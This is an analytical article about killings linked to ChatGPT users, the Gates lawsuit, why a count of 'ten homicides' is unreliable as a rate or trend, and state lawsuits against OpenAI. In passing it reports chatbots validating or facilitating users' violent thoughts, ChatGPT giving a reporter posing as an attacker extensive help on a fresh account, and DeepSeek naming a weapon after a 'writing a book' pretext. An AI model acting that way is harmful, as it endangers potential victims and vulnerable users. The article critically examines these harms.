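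Scripted tests also can't show what happens in real conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore and colleagues' study of real conversations from 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them, found 82 messages in which users expressed violent thoughts about others. The chatbots validated the users' feelings in 59.6% of cases and encouraged or facilitated violence in 17%. The 17% figure is lower than the figure of about a third also reported for this study, but it represents only about 14 messages, and most of them could have come from one user.

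The 17% and CCDH's 75.8% measure different things, so both can be right. CCDH counted practical answers to people who had hinted at a motive. Moore and colleagues looked at replies to people who said something violent, whether or not they asked for anything. Chatbots may recognize danger more readily in an openly violent statement than in a plain question from someone who has already given cause for concern. That would fit the Florida chats, as Mall describes them.

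Results can also vary from one attempt to the next. When Follman tested ChatGPT in April 2026 by posing as a would-be attacker, it refused to help him on one account, but on a new account it gave him extensive help before it began to refuse. This was one reporter's experiment, but it shows why a single refusal is weak evidence that a safeguard works.

### Where Gates fits

The Gates case is much more like Florida than Tumbler Ridge in what OpenAI knew. No public evidence so far shows that OpenAI's software flagged Cheryl Gates's chats, or that an employee read them, before the police became involved. James Gates can allege that OpenAI should have noticed, but unlike the Tumbler Ridge families, he can't allege that its staff discussed the danger and decided to say nothing.

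He may have a stronger argument about ChatGPT's answers themselves, because the questions he attributes to his wife pointed to one identifiable man and some were allegedly about concealment. But neither of the other users appears to have offered an innocent explanation like hers.

A warning could also have worked differently in Charlotte because there was one possible victim. Warning Gates himself might have been enough, even if the police did not believe there was a plot, though it could have endangered his wife if her fears were real. At Florida State University, nobody could have warned everyone without closing the campus, so a useful report would have had to lead police to Ikner.

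If internal records show that the software flagged his wife's account in July or August 2025, his case would start to resemble the one from Tumbler Ridge.

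## What the count of ten homicides measures

On 6 November 2026, Tom's Guide reported on the Gates lawsuit under a headline calling it "the 10th homicide" that people had accused ChatGPT of abetting in less than two years. But James Gates is alive, so his case is at most an attempted homicide, and prosecutors dropped that charge for lack of evidence. The count of ten can be right only if it includes unproven attempts.

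It isn't clear which ten cases the headline refers to or where the number comes from. The number probably refers to cases rather than victims. If it included everyone killed or wounded, the Florida State University shooting alone would account for eight, with two dead and six wounded, and Tumbler Ridge would bring the total far above ten.

### Nine known cases

At least nine cases since the start of 2025 link a ChatGPT user to killing other people, or to an actual or alleged attack that might have killed them. The table is surely incomplete, and it excludes Jane Doe's stalking case because her former partner faces no known charge of attempted murder.

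| Date and place | People killed, not counting the attacker | Criminal charge | Suit against OpenAI | Chats made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025, Las Vegas | 0 | No, the attacker died | None known | Police described them |
| February 2025, Readfield, Maine | 1 | Yes, found not criminally responsible | None known | A witness described his use |
| April 2025, Florida State University | 2 | Yes, awaiting trial | Yes | Yes |
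| July to September 2025, Charlotte (*Gates*, alleged) | 0 | Yes, dropped | Yes | Excerpts in the complaint |
| August 2025, Greenwich (Adams) | 1 | No, the killer died | Yes | Excerpts in the killer's own videos |
| Early 2026, Seoul | 2 | Yes | None known | Police described them |
| February 2026, Tumbler Ridge | 8 | No, the killer died | Yes | Excerpts in the press |
| April 2026, University of South Florida | 2 | Yes | None known | Prosecutors described them |
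| August 2026, Acton, Massachusetts | 2 | Yes, pleaded not guilty | None known | Prosecutors described them |

These nine cases involve 18 deaths. Only four of the cases have led to a known lawsuit against OpenAI, and in one of those, *Gates*, nobody died.

### Chats as help and chats as evidence

Four of the cases led to lawsuits, in which the plaintiffs say ChatGPT encouraged or helped the user. In most of the other cases, police and prosecutors have used the chats only to show what the user was thinking.

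In Seoul, prosecutors allege that a 21-year-old woman gave three men alcohol mixed with benzodiazepine, a sedative, according to Jezebel's *Seriously, Please Stop Using AI to Plan Your Murders*. The first man survived after two days in a coma. Prosecutors say she then asked ChatGPT more questions about doses, and the next two men died. Her defense is that the deaths were accidental. The court had set her trial for June 2026.

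That defense makes the chats important to the prosecution. Someone who has asked whether a mixture can kill will struggle to claim she had no idea it could. Nam Eonho, a lawyer for one of the victims' families, told NBC News that without the chats it would be "difficult to prove the defendant's intent to kill." This argument doesn't depend on ChatGPT's reply. If it warned her that the mixture could be fatal, as the leaflet in a box of sedatives does, the warning would strengthen the case against her and weaken any case against OpenAI.

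This distinction is easy to lose in a summary. OECD's *South Korean Woman Used ChatGPT to Plan Fatal Drug Poisonings* (2026) is an entry in an incident monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. It reports that police cited the woman's questions as evidence of intent, but also calls ChatGPT's output "instrumental" in planning the crimes. The summary is labeled "AI generated", and the OECD warns against treating the monitor's contents as its official view. Someone counting cases from entries like this one would probably list Seoul as a case in which ChatGPT helped.

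The Acton case is even further from abetting. On 11 August 2026 police found a woman and her 14-year-old son dead at home. Prosecutors charged her other son, 17, with both murders. District Attorney Marian Ryan said he had used ChatGPT and the internet to look for "theoretical ideas or fantasy stories" about the killing of his family, according to CP24's *Teen charged with murder of mother and brother used ChatGPT to create* (2026), a CNN report on a Canadian news site. She compared the stories to Gothic novels.

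In the remarks CNN quoted, Ryan didn't describe ChatGPT's replies or suggest that it had encouraged him. Many harmless people write about murder, though his stories may show that he was preoccupied with violence. His father told police that the boy had had behavior problems over the past year and that the family had hidden knives from him. The court ordered a mental health evaluation for Ryan and held him without bail.

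In the University of South Florida case, prosecutors say the suspect asked ChatGPT about putting a person in a dumpster, and that he asked before the two victims, both doctoral students, disappeared. That timing can be evidence of planning, whereas a question asked after a death is more likely to show panic or a cover-up. Jezebel also mentions a former NFL linebacker who allegedly asked ChatGPT, on behalf of "a friend", about someone who had "stabbed herself" and wasn't responding. That case isn't in the table because ChatGPT's answer can't have caused an injury that had already happened.

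The Maine case is harder to classify. A forensic psychologist testified that the man had used ChatGPT for up to 14 hours a day and believed his wife had become part machine. The case resembles the killing of Suzanne Adams, but a delusion and heavy ChatGPT use in the same person don't show which came first. The Las Vegas case is also uncertain. Police said the man had used ChatGPT to look up explosives and guns, which could have given him practical help or no more than he would have found with a search engine.

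Counting only cases in which somebody has sued OpenAI for encouraging or helping an attacker therefore gives four cases and eleven deaths. Adding the linebacker to the table gives ten cases. Adding Gates to the nine people killed at Florida State University, in Greenwich and inside the school in Tumbler Ridge also gives ten. Tom's Guide may have used either list or neither.

### One attack and 37 lawsuits

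The number of lawsuits is an even less reliable measure of how many attacks there have been. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, counted more than 50 suits in early September alleging that ChatGPT had caused psychological harm, physical injury or death to users or people around them. The Tumbler Ridge attack alone accounted for 37 of them, or 73% if the total was 51.

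Tumbler Ridge's real share was probably somewhat lower, because "more than 50" looks cautious. In July, lawyers had counted about two dozen coordinated state cases in California. Adding the 37 Tumbler Ridge suits, which are in federal court, brings the total to about 61, before counting any from Florida State University. Tumbler Ridge would then account for about 61% of the suits.

The total has grown since. OpenAI has faced at least 75 injury suits: the 33 coordinated state cases known by 1 December, the 37 Tumbler Ridge suits, four over the Florida State University shooting and one by the estate of Adams's killer. This count excludes British Columbia's suit and all privacy suits.

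For the nine cases in the first table, Tumbler Ridge's share depends heavily on what one counts:

| Unit | All nine cases | Tumbler Ridge | Tumbler Ridge's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users | 9 | 1 | 11% |
| People killed | 18 | 8 | 44% |
| Private suits against OpenAI | 44 | 37 | 84% |

The 44 suits are the 37 from Tumbler Ridge, four from Florida, two over the Adams killing, and *Gates*.

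Deaths are the right unit for measuring what the victims and their families lost. Users are a better unit for judging how often OpenAI's safeguards fail with a dangerous person, since one failure can lead to eight deaths or none. The number of suits mostly reflects how many people an attack hurt and how their lawyers chose to file. A school shooting has many more possible plaintiffs than a killing at home, even if ChatGPT's responses were equally bad in both cases.

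### Why ten cases don't give a rate

About 900 million people used ChatGPT each week in February 2026, so ten homicides would be one for every 90 million weekly users. The ten are only the known cases, and the real number could be much larger.

If ChatGPT's users kill at a rate of one per 100,000 people a year, which is about the rate in western Europe and low by world standards, they would commit roughly 9,000 killings a year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anybody. Its users differ from the general population in age, income and country, so this estimate could be far off. But even if it is ten times too high, ChatGPT users would still kill 900 people a year. Most of those killers probably never mentioned the killing to ChatGPT, but some may have, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how many.

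A better denominator would be the number of users who tell ChatGPT they want to hurt a real person. OpenAI might be able to estimate that number, though its software misses some of these users. Its figure of more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 is too narrow to use instead, because it covers only the users OpenAI found and decided to report.

National crime figures can't show whether ChatGPT has led to additional murders either. Murders in the United States fell sharply in 2025 while ChatGPT was gaining users, so it didn't cause a widespread increase in killings. But the country still has more than ten thousand murders a year, and a few dozen extra would be too few to notice in that total.

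### Why they don't show a trend or a cause

Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT reportedly linked to first murder* presented the August 2025 Adams killing as the first such case, but the Maine killing and the Florida State University shooting had already happened. The public learned about the Maine man's ChatGPT use from testimony in October 2025 and saw the Florida chats in April 2026. The rise from the first case to the tenth in about fourteen months therefore partly reflects when the links to ChatGPT became public.

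The Wall Street Journal's original report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, was more careful. It said this appeared to be the first "documented" murder involving a troubled person who had talked extensively with a chatbot. A count of documented cases can rise as people document older ones, even while the violence is falling.

Some of the increase may still be real. More people use ChatGPT than in early 2025, so more killers would have used it even if it made nobody more dangerous. Police have also learned to look for chat logs. A researcher would need to take a fixed sample of homicides from each year and search the suspects' devices the same way each time to find a trend.

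Adding cases together doesn't show causation either. The count would be ten whether ChatGPT made no difference in any of the killings or a decisive difference in one, even though one such case would be serious. The count also can't include anyone ChatGPT may have talked out of violence, because there is no police file for an attack that never happened. ChatGPT could be causing more deaths than the headline suggests, or preventing more than it causes.

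### How a case becomes known

Somebody has to suspect a crime before police will look for chat logs. If a doctor mistakes a poisoning for a natural illness, nobody will search the poisoner's phone. In Charlotte, the ChatGPT logs might have stayed private without the handwritten note, whether or not anyone had poisoned Gates.

Somebody then has to make the chats public. Prosecutors tend to do this when the chats help their case, so the public hears more about the defendant's questions that suggest guilt than about ChatGPT's replies. When the attacker is dead, there may be no trial, and the victim's family may have to depend on OpenAI for the logs, as Adams's estate has.

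Lawyers also affect which cases get attention. The plaintiffs' firm Edelson advertises that it filed the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI, the first case over AI-facilitated stalking, and the first alleging that AI helped design a mass casualty event. It says it represents more families in AI harm cases than any other firm in the world. A bereaved family is more likely to sue if a firm that seeks such cases works in its country. Eight of the nine cases in the table happened in the United States or Canada, although most ChatGPT users live elsewhere.

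When a case enters the count can depend on publicity. Tech Justice Law filed four suits in October, and its press release two days later announced only three of them (Tech Justice Law, 2026). The release left out *Gates*, which became the "10th homicide" only when the national press noticed it in November.

Finally, the count leaves out cases involving other chatbots. In the newsletter Court Watch, reporter Peter Beck describes how Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man, took knives to Miami's airport to attack a truck that Google's chatbot Gemini had allegedly told him was coming. No truck came, and he killed himself three days later. Google says Gemini referred him to a crisis line several times. In Wales, an 18-year-old murdered his mother in October 2025 after asking the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek whether a knife or a hammer was the better weapon. DeepSeek refused to answer until he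 said he was writing a book about serial killers. Reporters have good reason to focus on ChatGPT because it is so widely used, but a longer list of ChatGPT cases doesn't show that it is more dangerous than its competitors.

### The states' lawsuits

At least twelve states have also sued OpenAI, mostly over its claims about safety and its treatment of children:

- Florida sued in June 2026.
- Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued on 14 October.
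- Texas sued on 23 October.
- California and Oregon had sued by 17 November.

Florida's suit most closely resembles the private cases over killings. According to CP24, it alleges, among other things, that ChatGPT helped mass shooters, encouraged suicide and got minors addicted.

The eight suits of 14 October are another example of the problem with units. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states share the same counsel and that their complaints have long passages in common. Different judges will decide the suits, so OpenAI faces eight separate risks. But the suits repeat the same allegation, so together they are only slightly stronger evidence that ChatGPT is dangerous than one suit would be.

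Besides violence, these states complain about dangerous medical advice, poor tax advice, and the collection of children's data without proper consent. Some allegations concern AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, and Iowa has a separate claim about how OpenAI tested them.

Texas accuses OpenAI and Sam Altman of breaking consumer protection laws with a chatbot that often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) notes that Paxton, the state's attorney general, was running for the US Senate with support from Elon Musk, a competitor of OpenAI. That is a reason to check the allegations carefully, though they may still be true.

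California's suit may matter more to OpenAI, since the company is based there. KGTV's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk. A public nuisance unreasonably interferes with the health or safety of a whole community. The attorney general said OpenAI had "endangered the public," according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). Oregon's suit focuses on children, according to Campbell's *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety* (2026).

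The states have an easier task than Gates in one respect. A state bringing a deception claim generally has to prove that OpenAI misled consumers about its product, not that ChatGPT caused a particular death. It can cite a killing as an example without proving what the killer would have done without ChatGPT. A state could therefore win while Gates loses, or the reverse.

The state suits might also produce the missing numbers. A state that says OpenAI exaggerated ChatGPT's safety has good reason to demand records showing how many conversations the company flagged for violence and how many of those included practical help from ChatGPT. These records would leave out the conversations OpenAI's software missed, so the state would also need an expert to check a random sample of unflagged conversations.
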